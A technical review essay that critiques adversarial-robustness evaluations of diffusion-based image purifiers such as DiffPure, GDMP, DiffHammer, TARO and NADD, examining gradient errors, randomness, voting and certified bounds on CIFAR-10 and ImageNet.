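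- Most attacks averaged over only 10 to 20 noise draws. The gradient estimate went on improving noticeably up to about 64.

They measured the size of these errors on a single CIFAR-10 image. At DiffPure's usual setting, the rounding problem gave a relative error of 100%, meaning that the difference between the wrong gradient and the right one was as long as the right one. This doesn't support their description of the two gradients as nearly at right angles, because two gradients of equal length with that error are only 60 degrees apart, and an attacker could still make progress with the wrong one. They also infer, from the library being the standard choice, that earlier attacks had this problem.

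With corrected gradients and one purification of each finished image, DiffPure's accuracy was 48.05%, compared with the 62.11% that Liu and colleagues had reported. Kassis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the earlier gradients. The difference is too large to be sampling error, which is about three percentage points for their 256 test images. But they compared their result with a published figure instead of running the same attack with and without the corrections. They also used 128 draws per step, and Lee and Kim's results show that attack settings alone can make a difference of 17 points.

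DiffAttack had already reached 46.88%, lower than the corrected attack's 48.05%, and Lee and Kim's surrogate was about as effective. For plain DiffPure under this protocol, the corrected attack therefore confirms the 2023 results and shows that Liu and colleagues' figure was too high. However, it needed only 10 attack steps, while others had used up to 200.

Exact gradients also made the attack stronger in a more controlled comparison, but by a smaller margin. Kassis and colleagues ran the same attack on the larger classifier with surrogate gradients and with their own exact gradients, this time taking a majority vote over ten purifications. Accuracy was 43.75% with the surrogate gradients and 39.45% with the exact ones, a difference of 11 images out of 256.

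### Guidance that the gradient leaves out

Guided-DDPM purification (GDMP), by Jinyi Wang and colleagues, tries to stop DiffPure from losing the content of an image. At each denoising step it adds a guidance term,

−k · ∇D(x̂ₜ, xₜ),

where D measures the distance between the image under purification and an equally noisy copy of the input, and k sets the strength. The term pulls the result towards the input. On CIFAR-10, GDMP runs four rounds of 36 steps each.

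The guidance preserves content but appears to preserve the attack too. Lee and Kim compared GDMP without guidance to GDMP guided by each of two distance measures, squared error and the structural similarity index (SSIM).

| Guidance | No attack | BPDA | PGD with surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Squared error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| SSIM | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

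Under BPDA, all three versions scored within two points of each other. With better gradients, the version most accurate on clean images was by far the least robust.

Correct gradients are harder to compute for a guided purifier because the guidance is itself a gradient. Differentiating it requires second derivatives, but standard software treats such a term as a constant by default. The input also affects the result both as the starting point and through the guidance, and ordinary checkpointing accounts only for the starting point.

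With both problems corrected, Kassis and colleagues measured 19.53% accuracy for GDMP, compared with 24.53% for the best surrogate attack they cite, a figure taken from another paper. This is a modest improvement in the attack for an error they call disastrous. They report a relative error above 10⁴ when the attack ignores guidance gradients and conclude that the resulting gradient is essentially meaningless. Yet they also say that Lee and Kim's attack left those gradients out, and it still reduced GDMP's accuracy from 76% to about 24%. PGD for ℓ∞ budgets uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a gradient can still be useful even if its length is very wrong.

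MimicDiffusion, by Kaiyu Song and colleagues, is a more extreme case because it starts from pure noise, so the input influences the result only through guidance. It is meant to follow the path the diffusion model would have taken from a clean input. According to *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024), it uses two kinds of guidance based on Manhattan distance, the sum of absolute differences.

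A one-dimensional version shows what happens to the gradient. Start from a random number n and repeatedly move a tenth of the way towards the input x:

x̂ ← x̂ + 0.1 · (x − x̂)

After 30 steps, x̂ = 0.04·n + 0.96·x, so the true derivative of the output with respect to the input is 0.96. The input affects the output only through the guidance term 0.1·(x − x̂), so software that treats this term as a constant computes a derivative of zero. The attacker then has no gradient to follow, even though the output nearly copies the input. GDMP, by contrast, starts from a noisy copy of the input, so an attack that ignores its guidance still receives part of the gradient.

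MimicDiffusion's designers had reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the smaller classifier. Once Kassis and colleagues included the guidance gradients, it fell to 2.73%. This drop combines a better attack with a stricter way of counting. They purified each attacked image 128 times and counted it as lost if even one result was misclassified. Under that rule, an image that the system labels correctly 97% of the time has only about a 2% chance of surviving:

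0.97¹²⁸ ≈ 0.02

When they took a majority vote over the 128 results instead, accuracy was 25.78%. The missing gradients probably explain most of the fall from 92.67% to about 26%, since a majority vote usually helps the defence. The stricter count explains the rest. They give no figure for a single purification and did not rerun the original attack under their own protocol.

### Does the attack target the score model?

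Kassis and colleagues also use a theorem to explain why attacks with exact gradients succeed. Diffusion purifiers are supposed to be safe because their outputs follow the distribution of natural images. According to the theorem, a gradient attack in effect changes the score model, so that the purifier produces adversarial images instead.

The proof starts with the probability that the system mislabels an input x. Call the sequence of images from the noisy one to the purified result x̂₀ a path. Then

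Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong | x̂₀) · p(path | x) d(path).

Only the second factor depends on x, so

∇Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong | x̂₀) · ∇ₓ p(path | x) d(path).

The classifier's gradient does not appear in this formula, and Kassis and colleagues conclude that the attack works on the purifier's output distribution alone. They then rewrite the same quantity as an average over the purifier's random numbers, which is what an attacker using EOT estimates:

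∇Q(x) = −E[ ∇ₓ M_y(x̂₀) ]

where M_y is the probability the classifier gives to the true class. Applying the chain rule to this average gives

∇Q(x) = −E[ Jᵀ · ∇M_y(x̂₀) ],

with J the purifier's matrix of derivatives for fixed random numbers. The classifier's gradient is now back. Since the two expressions are equal, neither can show that the attack targets the purifier rather than the classifier.

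The theorem also wrongly gives the score model's weights a subscript x, as though they depended on the input, and describes the attacker as maximising the error over those weights. In a real attack the weights are fixed, and the attacker can change only x, within the budget, which changes the images the network processes and therefore its output. An attacker who could choose the weights could make the purifier produce anything.

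The proof assumes so little that the theorem applies to both fragile and robust purifiers, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. Each line of the proof holds for a purifier that only adds Gaussian noise, which has no score model to attack. The proof also holds for a perfect score model in the two-dimensional example, where changing x2 achieves nothing and the attacker has to move the input along the axis towards the other class.

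What it does establish is that the input steers the purifier's output and that exact gradients, averaged over the noise, give the direction in which to steer. This is a fair objection to treating a purifier as a fixed filter that an attacker can only try to slip past. But steering does not imply weakness. Kassis and colleagues quote a formula for the output of an ideal purifier,

p(x̂₀ | x) ∝ p(x̂₀) · exp( −α·‖x̂₀ − x‖² / (2·(1 − α)) ),

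which favours natural images close to the input. Suppose that two equally probable natural images lie a distance D apart and that the attacker starts at one of them. They have to move the input by D/2 before the purifier becomes as likely to return the other. An ideal purifier can be steered, then, but only by changes that are large compared with the distance between natural images.

Kassis and colleagues support the theorem with their finding that DiffAttack's extra loss brought no consistent benefit once the gradients were correct. Under a majority vote, the extra loss made no difference against DiffPure on CIFAR-10, lowered GDMP's accuracy by 2 points and made the attack 9 points weaker on an ImageNet classifier. These results fit their account, but they would also fit the simpler explanation that the extra loss had mainly compensated for poor gradients.

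The evidence that real score models have exploitable errors comes from the experiments. If CIFAR-10 classes are too far apart for a change of 8/255 to move an image from one to another, the successful attacks must exploit errors in the score model, the classifier or both. We can't tell which from the published accuracies, but people could look at the purified images. A cat that had turned into a convincing truck would point to an error in the score model, while one that still looked like an ordinary cat would point to an error in the classifier.

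## How much of a purifier's robustness comes from randomness?

Most of the tests that measured DiffPure's accuracy at about 46% purified each finished adversarial image only once. The purifier draws new random numbers each time, so the label may change if someone submits the same image again. These tests are therefore weak evidence of how accurate DiffPure would be if an attacker could keep trying, or if a defender purified several copies and took a vote.

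Suppose that a purifier mislabels an attacked image on 10% of draws, where a draw is one complete purification with fresh random numbers. An attacker with ten tries succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

If the defender instead takes the majority label of ten draws, the attacker needs more than half of them to fail. The probability of six or more failures is

Σ (k = 6 to 10) C(10, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00015,

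or about 0.015%.

Both calculations assume that the draws for a given image are independent and equally likely to fail. That holds if the purifier uses fresh random numbers each time. If it reuses a fixed seed or returns a stored answer, a second try gives the same result as the first.

A test with one draw per image also can't show how failures are spread across images. Suppose purifier A has a 10% chance of mislabelling each attacked image on any draw, while purifier B always mislabels the same 10% of images and no others. Both score 90% on a single draw. If an image counts as a failure when any of ten draws is mislabelled, A's accuracy falls to 35%, whereas a majority vote over the ten draws raises it to almost 100%. B's accuracy is 90% in both cases.

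Three measures distinguish these cases. For N draws on each of S attacked images, let Aᵢⱼ be 1 if the classifier mislabels image j on draw i and 0 otherwise.

- **Average robust accuracy** is the share of all draws that give the right label, 1 − (1/NS) · Σⱼ Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ. A single draw per image estimates this.
- **Worst-case robust accuracy** is 1 − (1/S) · Σⱼ maxᵢ Aᵢⱼ, so one wrong draw is enough to lose the image.
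- **Majority-vote robust accuracy** is the share of images for which the most common label over the draws is correct.

Worst-case accuracy over N runs falls as N grows, even without an attacker. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) ran DiffPure ten times on each of 512 clean CIFAR-10 images. The predicted label was correct in 91.0% of runs, but only 76.6% of images were labelled correctly all ten times.

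### Attackers who can try again

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this threat the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in (*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, 2023). The attacker submits the same input repeatedly and needs to see only the label.

One test of repeated tries used randomised smoothing, which already takes a vote over noisy copies of each image. It compared a version that drew new noise for every prediction with one that always reused the same noise. As the number of tries grew, the random version became less accurate than the fixed one, even with the usual 100 copies per vote. Voting therefore reduces the risk from repeated tries but does not remove it.

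The threat matters most where retrying is easy and a single success is valuable. Wang and colleagues give the example of logging in to a system, and mention laboratories whose face recognition allows five attempts. Such a lockout limits N. Kassis and colleagues point out that filters for spam, phishing and child sexual abuse material may keep no record of earlier attempts, in which case the sender can retry indefinitely. Practising on a private copy of the defence helps a white-box attacker choose a promising image, but doesn't reveal which random numbers the real system will draw.

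A tester needs at least as many draws as the attacker has tries. Wang and colleagues prove that with fewer, no unbiased estimate of the risk exists. If n of the tester's N draws fail, the best unbiased estimate of the probability of surviving M tries is

C(N − M, n) / C(N, n).

A tester who runs a randomised purifier N times on an attacked image can estimate the defence's chance of surviving M runs as the chance that M runs picked at random from those N include no failures. For example, one failure in 20 runs gives an estimate of 50% for surviving ten. In tests of DiffPure, 46.3% of the attacked images fooled the defence on some runs but not others. Testing with a single run overstated accuracy over ten runs by 17.9 percentage points.

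### When an averaged gradient misleads the attacker

EOT averages gradients over many random draws, which works well if one change to the image can fool most of them. Wang and colleagues argue that diffusion purifiers often don't meet this condition, because different draws have different weaknesses and their gradients point in different directions. They call this the gradient dilemma.

A small example shows how averaging gradients over random draws could weaken an attack. Suppose the attacker can make a change of ℓ2 length at most 1, and that 60% of draws fail if the change reaches more than 0.9 to the right, while the other 40% fail if it reaches more than 0.9 upwards. If each draw's gradient has length 1 and points in the direction that makes that draw fail, the average gradient is (0.6, 0.4). A change of length 1 in that direction is about (0.83, 0.55), which fools no draws, whereas a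 change of length 1 straight to the right would fool 60% of them.

DiffHammer looks for the largest group of draws that a single change can fool, and concentrates on that group. Each step works as follows:

1. Purify the current image ten times. For each result, record the classifier's loss and its gradient at the purified image.
2. Find one shift of the purified images that should fool as many draws as possible, judging by these gradients.
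3. Give each draw a weight between 0 and 1 according to how likely the shift is to fool it.
4. Average the classifier gradients using these weights.
5. Pass the average back through one representative purification and use the result to update the image.

The ten purifications at each step also test the image from the previous step on ten random draws. Passing one gradient back through the purifier instead of ten makes the attack about ten times faster. Using all ten gradients lowered DiffPure's average accuracy by only another 3.5 points.

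The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255, with ten draws per image. PGD here uses ordinary averaged gradients. Likelihood maximisation applies the purification step from the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC) and then an ordinary classifier.

| Purifier | Average, PGD | Average, DiffHammer | Worst case, PGD | Worst case, DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 52.7% | 42.5% | 31.1% | 22.7% |
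| GDMP | 49.4% | 41.6% | 36.9% | 27.5% |
| Likelihood maximisation | 18.0% | 16.2% | 9.4% | 8.0% |

DiffHammer usually came close to its best result within 10 to 30 steps.

The last row gives reason to doubt RDC's robustness. RDC's designers measured 71.7% accuracy for likelihood maximisation with an ordinary classifier when they attacked it using BPDA. Plain PGD with gradients through the purification itself reduced average accuracy to 18.0%. Wang and colleagues conjecture that RDC's robustness comes mainly from its diffusion classifier, but that classifier had only 35.9% accuracy when RDC's designers tested it alone. The complete RDC needs to be retested with better gradients.

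As in Lee and Kim's tests, purification weakened classifiers that were already robust. One adversarially trained classifier had 60.0% accuracy by itself. With DiffPure in front, its average accuracy under the attacks was 52% to 54%, and its worst-case accuracy was 35% to 36%.

These results support the selective attack better than Wang and colleagues' theorem does. They consider two groups of draws whose best attacks lie far apart, and conclude that averaging over both groups is less effective than attacking one alone. But their proof compares the average loss over both groups with the loss on only one, and leaves out the loss on the other, which could be very negative. It therefore doesn't show that the averaged attack fools fewer draws.

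### The dispute over DiffHammer

Kassis and colleagues reject the idea that draws divide into vulnerable and less vulnerable groups. They argue that an attacker with correct gradients can steer the whole purification process, so DiffHammer's selection is unnecessary. They reran the attacks on 256 CIFAR-10 images at ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255, using their corrected gradients and ten draws per image. "Standard" is AutoAttack with full gradients.

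| Attack | DiffPure, worst case | DiffPure, majority vote | GDMP, worst case | GDMP, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| Standard | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| DiffAttack | 15.63% | 39.45% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| DiffHammer | 10.16% | 38.28% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

A majority vote more than doubles both purifiers' accuracy under the standard attack, but DiffPure still loses more than half of its clean accuracy of 91%.

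The results don't settle the dispute. DiffHammer did clearly worse than the standard attack against GDMP under a majority vote, by 22 images out of 256. It did better by 18 images against DiffPure in the worst case, the measure it was designed for. That gap is more than twice the expected sampling error, though Kassis and colleagues dismiss the worst-case differences as random variation. DiffHammer's selection therefore seems to hurt in the first comparison and help in the second. Kassis and colleagues' theorem about steering doesn't settle the dispute either, since it holds for any purifier.

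The stopping rule may also exaggerate how well all these attacks work. Kassis and colleagues test ten draws at each step and stop at the first success, for up to 100 steps, so one image can get as many as 1,000 draws. If 0.1% of draws fail by chance, the probability of at least one failure is 1% in ten draws but 63% in 1,000. Majority votes have a similar problem. When 30% of draws fail, a vote of ten goes wrong about 5% of the time, but at least one of 100 such votes almost certainly goes wrong. An image found this way on a private copy would often fail against the real system. Retesting the successful images with fresh draws would show how much this matters.

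### Smooth changes that survive a vote

Kassis and colleagues then designed an attack to defeat majority voting. Ordinary attacks change each pixel separately, which tends to produce fine speckle. Their low-frequency attack spreads each change over neighbouring pixels, so that brightness and colour vary smoothly. It adds a change δ to the image x and passes the result through a chain of smoothing filters, F. Each pixel has its own filter weights, which lets the attack smooth some areas more than others. The attacker adjusts δ and the filters together to solve

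minimise over δ and F: ℓ( F(x + δ) ) + c · max( LPIPS(x, F(x + δ)) − 0.05, 0 )

where ℓ is low when the defended system gives a wrong label, averaged over the purifier's draws. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look, based on the internal features of a neural network. The second term applies only when the images differ by more than 0.05, and the attacker discards any final image above that limit.

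Under this attack, DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 2.73% with the smaller classifier and 3.13% with the larger one, even though each vote used 128 draws. GDMP scored 0.00% and 0.39%. On ImageNet, no tested combination exceeded 0.39%. DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier scored 0.78% on CIFAR-10.

Kassis and colleagues explain that the purifier's noise easily masks abrupt pixel changes but not smooth ones. Noise alone can't explain why smooth changes survive better, because Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction. The denoising is a more likely explanation. Fine speckle resembles the noise that the score model has learned to remove, while smooth variation resembles the natural image content that the model has to preserve.

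This attack has no ℓ∞ limit, so it doesn't refute robustness claims made for ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255. It addresses the broader claim that purification removes changes people can't see. Its evidence against that claim depends on whether an LPIPS limit of 0.05 keeps the changes invisible. Kassis and colleagues take the limit from earlier research and show example images. But LPIPS is itself a neural network, and the attack uses its gradients, so the attacker might find visible changes that LPIPS scores as small. Asking people to compare the images would be a stronger check.

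### Fixing the random numbers

Researchers can test how robust a purifier is without the benefit of randomness by giving the attacker the exact random numbers that the purifier will use in the test. The purifier is then a fixed function, so the attacker doesn't need to average over random draws.

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 against attackers who knew some or all of the random numbers used. Both versions add random noise to the image, but only one also uses random numbers while removing it. When the attacker knew only the added noise, the version with random denoising kept much of its robustness, while the one with deterministic denoising lost nearly all of it. The version with random denoising lost most of its robustness only when the attacker also knew the random numbers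 used in denoising.

Liu and colleagues conclude that purifiers rely mainly on randomness, and they question the usual theory that added noise washes out the attack. The experiment, in which the attacker knows the noise in advance, is good evidence that randomness matters but weaker evidence against that theory. Noise can hide an attack only if the attacker can't predict it, so revealing the noise also removes the effect that the theory describes.

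Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, ran a similar test using PGD at ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and BPDA at ℓ∞ ≤ 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Unknown draws, no averaging | Unknown draws, averaged gradients | Known draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

The ImageNet figure for known draws is probably too high, because BPDA only approximates the purifier's gradients. For CIFAR-10, Liu and Wei quote a comparable result of 16.8% from Liu and colleagues.

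The fall from 71.9% to 23.7% overstates the role of randomness, because stronger attacks had already brought accuracy well below 71.9% without knowing the draws. Liu and colleagues used 200 attack steps and averaged 20 draws per gradient, which reduced the accuracy of their version with random denoising to 41.0%. Accuracy is 16.8% to 23.7% when the attacker knows the draws, which suggests that randomness accounts for roughly half of the robustness that remains on CIFAR-10.

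Liu and Wei attribute that share to gradient masking, meaning that randomness hides the best attack from the attacker. Some of it may be real protection. Let fail(δ, ξ) be 1 if change δ fools the purifier on draw ξ, and 0 otherwise. Then

max over δ of E_ξ[ fail(δ, ξ) ] ≤ E_ξ[ max over δ of fail(δ, ξ) ].

On the left, the attacker has to choose one change before seeing the random draw, while on the right they can choose a different change for each draw. Even a perfect attacker may therefore do worse when the draws are unknown, and a better search can't close that part of the gap. This protection weakens if the attacker can resubmit an image.

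Attacks found for different draws differ a lot. Liu and Wei measured the cosine similarity between the attacks' changes to the image, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. It averaged only 0.08 between attacks on two different fixed draws, and was 0.17 between an attack with averaged gradients and one made for a known draw. When they tested an attack made for one fixed draw on another, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.4%. These results fit Wang and colleagues' view that draws have different weaknesses. However, each draw may have many successful attacks, so two searches can find different ones even if a single attack would work on both draws.

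In an earlier experiment, Lucas and colleagues measured DiffPure's accuracy under attack as 67% with fixed noise and 88% with random noise, and concluded that most of its robustness came from denoising rather than randomness. Their attack was probably weak, because 88% is close to DiffPure's accuracy without an attack. They also described the initial noise as DiffPure's only source of randomness, although its denoising steps add more. If those steps stayed random, the result agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that a purifier keeps much of its robustness when the attacker knows only the initial noise.

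Liu and colleagues also tried to improve the part of the robustness that doesn't depend on randomness. They reshaped changes that fool a classifier to look more like Gaussian noise, then trained the diffusion model to remove them. This raised accuracy both with known random draws and in the ordinary white-box test, where DiffPure went from 55.96% to 62.11%. The 62.11% that Kassis and colleagues compared with their 48.05% is for this retrained version. Liu and colleagues' stronger attack reduced plain DiffPure's accuracy to 48.93%, almost the same as the result with corrected gradients.

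### Does purification bring an image closer to the original?

Liu and Wei found that purification moved attacked images further from their clean versions, although a purifier might be expected to bring them closer. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance from the originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 afterwards, and structural similarity fell from 0.97 to 0.80. They found the same effect on ImageNet, with deterministic denoising, and when uniform noise replaced the attack.

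Most of the output's movement away from the original image comes from the purifier's random numbers. They caused about 170 times as much variance in the output as small changes to the input did. This movement need not change the label, since two pictures of the same cat can differ in many pixels.

With the random numbers fixed, purification does bring clean and attacked images closer to each other. Liu and Wei define the compression rate of a purifier f as

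‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖,

where η is a small random change. A rate of 0.25 means that the purified images are a quarter as far apart as the inputs were. They varied the amount of noise the purifier added and compared this rate with accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with known draws.

| Noise level (step out of 1,000) | Compression rate, random denoising | Accuracy | Compression rate, deterministic denoising | Accuracy |
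|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% | 0.641 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% | 0.364 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% | 0.281 | 10.9% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% | 0.241 | 15.6% |

Accuracy was higher with stronger compression for both kinds of denoising. At level 100 with random denoising, a rate of 0.231 would shrink an attack of length 1.08 to about 0.25. That is close to the average change of 0.30 that Carlini and Wagner used to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, which is consistent with the purifier protecting some images and not others.

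The rate describes random changes, though, and an attacker can look for directions that the purifier compresses less. Liu and Wei's analysis suggests that these directions lie along the data manifold, because purification mainly compresses changes that leave the manifold and largely preserves changes along it.

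## Which of these defences have held up so far?

The strongest support for a claim of robustness is a mathematical proof. The next best is a failed adaptive attack by other researchers. A failed attack by the defence's own designers is weaker evidence, because they may have stopped looking too soon. Most of the highest scores for recent purifiers are supported only by the designers' own attacks.

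### A vote with a guarantee

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues proposed a purifier with a guarantee in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), at about the same time as DiffPure appeared. It uses randomised smoothing, the voting method that also certifies diffusion classifiers. For each vote, the diffusion model denoises one noisy copy of the input in a single step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. If all the other labels count as one rival, the earlier formula for the certified ℓ2 radius simplifies to

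R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where σ is the noise level and p_A, the winning label's share of the votes, is above one half.

An attacker who knows every weight can't break this bound, because the proof already assumes the worst possible network. The attacker's change δ only shifts the centre of the Gaussian cloud of noisy images. The denoiser and classifier then act as one fixed rule that divides all possible noisy images into those that get the winning label and those that don't. Among all rules that give the label a share p_A before the attack, the one most favourable to the attacker is a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even then, the label keeps a share of

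Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

With σ = 0.5 and a share of 90%, for example, a change of length 0.3 can't reduce the share below 75%. A flaw in the diffusion model may lower the number of images the defence can certify, but it can't make a certificate false.

One such system, the earlier method in Chen, Dong and colleagues' comparison, had a certified accuracy of about 65% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

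Larger radii need many votes. The defender can't observe p_A exactly and has to use a lower bound estimated from a sample. If all n votes agree, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n), which gives these radii for σ = 0.5:

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p_A | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 |

Each vote requires running the denoiser and the classifier once. The common budget of ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 1.74, so certifying an image against that budget this way would take about 27,000 votes, all unanimous. More noise would extend the radius, but it would also destroy more of the image and make a unanimous vote less likely.

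The certificate doesn't cover longer changes, such as those the low-frequency attack can make. It also applies only to the vote, not to a single purification. Someone could take such a vote over DiffPure's outputs, but no practical number of votes would certify an image against the longest change an ℓ∞ attacker can make at 8/255, because DiffPure's noise at its usual setting is only about a tenth as large as that change.

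### Attacks by other researchers

None of the purifiers in the earlier sections kept its original accuracy after other researchers attacked it adaptively. DiffPure now does worse than adversarial training. Analysis by Synthesis, the MNIST classifier with one VAE per digit, has lost the least accuracy.

A newer defence, CLIPure by Mingkun Zhang and colleagues, did much worse. It uses the image–caption model CLIP and cleans each input with gradient steps at test time. Its two versions had reported accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) traced these figures to a software default that leaves out second derivatives, the same default that affects attacks on guided purifiers. An attacker who accepts the default is in effect using BPDA with the identity approximation, perhaps without knowing it. When Wesego and Rooshenas kept the second derivatives,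 AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of both versions to 0.0%.

### Three high scores from designers' own attacks

Wesego and Rooshenas also propose their own purifier, TARO. Two other purifiers with high scores appear in *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) and *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which introduces CMAP. The table compares PGD tests of all three on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255. The tests all used the same type of classifier and averaged 20 random draws per gradient.

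| Purifier | Attack steps | Gradients through the purifier | Images per run | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARO | 20 | One-step approximation | 512 | 93.4% | 88.3% |
| NADD | 200 | Complete | 512 | 90.2% | 59.5% |
| CMAP | 200 | Taken from a different process | 500 | 88.7% | 74.6% |

The purifier with the lowest score is the only one whose designers computed complete gradients for this test.

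### TARO

Like CLIPure, TARO changes the input by taking gradient steps at test time. At each of 20 steps, it adds noise to the current image at two levels and denoises both copies. The estimate from the noisier copy, u_c, has lost much of the attack but also some of the picture's detail. The other estimate, u_f, keeps more of both. TARO then moves the image towards

u_c + γ · (u_f − u_c), with γ = 1.4,

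a point slightly beyond u_f on the line from u_c.

Wesego and Rooshenas ran a stricter test on 128 images, using AutoAttack with gradients through all the cleaning steps. TARO's accuracy was 71.1%, 17 points lower than in the test with approximate gradients. Score-Opt, an older purifier of the same kind, had 74.2% in the stricter test, so TARO's large lead over it in the main results disappeared. Even 71.1% may overstate TARO's robustness, because AutoAttack was much weaker than PGD in Lee and Kim's tests of DiffPure, and Wesego and Rooshenas don't report a PGD test with complete gradients.

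Another result suggests that the ℓ∞ attack was weak. Under PGD with ℓ2 ≤ 0.5, TARO's accuracy was 69.2%, far below its 88.3% at ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255. DiffPure shows the opposite pattern in the same tables, with 82% under ℓ2 and 51% under ℓ∞. Wesego and Rooshenas suggest that ℓ2 attacks produce smoother changes, which TARO corrects less well. But an ℓ2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by about 2.3/255, well below the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Many of the successful ℓ2 attacks may therefore fit within that limit, in which case the ℓ∞ attack failed to find them. Measuring the largest pixel change in each successful ℓ2 attack would test this.

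Wesego and Rooshenas also tried to rule out obstructed gradients by removing a simplification from TARO, which normally treats the target point as fixed while it updates the image. Accuracy was 86.5%, nearly the same as before. However, this test changes the defence and keeps the attack's one-step approximation, so it can't show how much that approximation weakened the attack.

There is better evidence for a combined version, TARO-2-AA. It adds a second model, trained on adversarial examples, which scores how much the difference between the input and the cleaned image resembles an attack. TARO-2-AA kept 87.5% accuracy under AutoAttack with complete gradients, again on 128 images. It also kept 90.1% under the low-frequency attack, which reduced two simpler diffusion purifiers to 0.0%. That test used 100 attack steps and 20 draws on 64 images, repeated three times.

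In a transfer test, low-frequency attacks made against a DiffPure-style purifier left the combined version with 94.7% accuracy. This shows that an attack that breaks one diffusion purifier doesn't necessarily break another, even when both use the same diffusion model. The result is weak evidence about an attacker who knows TARO. The direct low-frequency attack is more relevant, but it is unclear from the description whether the gradients ran through every cleaning step.

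Likelihood maximisation, which also takes gradient steps at test time, lost most of its reported accuracy to later attacks, so there is reason to wait for other attacks before concluding that a similar defence holds up. Wesego and Rooshenas still list the original accuracy figure for likelihood maximisation in their comparison.

### NADD

NADD starts with noise of standard deviation 16 on CIFAR-10, nearly 50 times DiffPure's level, and tries to preserve the image's content by referring back to the input. Its target x̄ is the input plus a random vector with a length between 0.75 and 1. Each denoising step mixes this target into the result. The published update rule simplifies to

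new image = (1 − w) · (result of an ordinary denoising step) + w · x̄.

In the ℓ∞ experiments, the weight w stays above 85% until the noise level has fallen to 0.585, and then the mixing stops.

Taken literally, this rule removes nearly all the added noise within a few steps and restores the input, along with any attack on it. The last steps then denoise an almost noise-free image as if its noise level were still 0.585, and they presumably do most of the purifying. This is consistent with one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, in which accuracy under attack was close to zero when the mixing continued to the end. But in another experiment, accuracy under attack rose as they increased the initial noise to 16, which is hard to explain if so little of that noise survives. The extra noise may have made the attack's gradients less useful.

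Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the output is likely to stay near the input. That doesn't guarantee the right label, since the input may be adversarial. Their proof that the output also moves at least a minimum distance away holds only if this minimum is below

1 / (2√(2π) · N),

where N is the number of steps. With 38 steps the limit is about 0.005, and the experiments use a minimum of 0.75.

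The attack on NADD is one of the better ones by a defence's own designers. NADD needs fewer than 38 denoising steps, so complete gradients fit in memory. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59.5% under PGD and 71.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 66.0% and 63.4% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same size. An attacker can choose the more effective method against each defence, so the fair comparison is between the lower figures, 59.5% and 63.4%, and adversarial training is still ahead.

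Nguyen and colleagues claim a record robust accuracy of 44.2% for NADD on ImageNet at ℓ∞ ≤ 4/255, about two points above the previous best purifier. They measured this with AutoAttack, which overstated NADD's robustness on CIFAR-10 by nearly 12 points relative to PGD. They leave attacks designed around NADD's mixing step to future work.

### Can a latent search keep gradients out?

Like Defense-GAN, CMAP searches for latent codes, but its generator is a consistency model, which is related to diffusion models and turns noise into an image in one step. CMAP starts from ten random codes and takes 200 gradient steps to make the generated images resemble the input. A penalty keeps the mean and variance of the codes close to those of ordinary noise. The classifier then labels all ten images, and CMAP returns the most common label.

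The codes are as long as the image, so the generator can produce a much wider range of images than a GAN with a short code. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a search with too many steps can reproduce the attacked input exactly. CMAP's protection therefore depends more on the penalty and on stopping early than on the generator being unable to produce adversarial images.

Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary white-box attacks struggle against CMAP because the search starts from random codes, so that changes to the input "cannot directly influence the latent space optimization". But every step of the search has the form

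zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η · ∇_z ℓ(zₜ, x),

and x is the attacker's image. The final codes depend on it through all 200 steps, even though the starting codes don't. The derivative follows the same recursion as Defense-GAN's, and an attacker can compute it step by step or estimate it by replaying the end of the search. The argument describes an inconvenience for standard attack software, which is obfuscation and not robustness.

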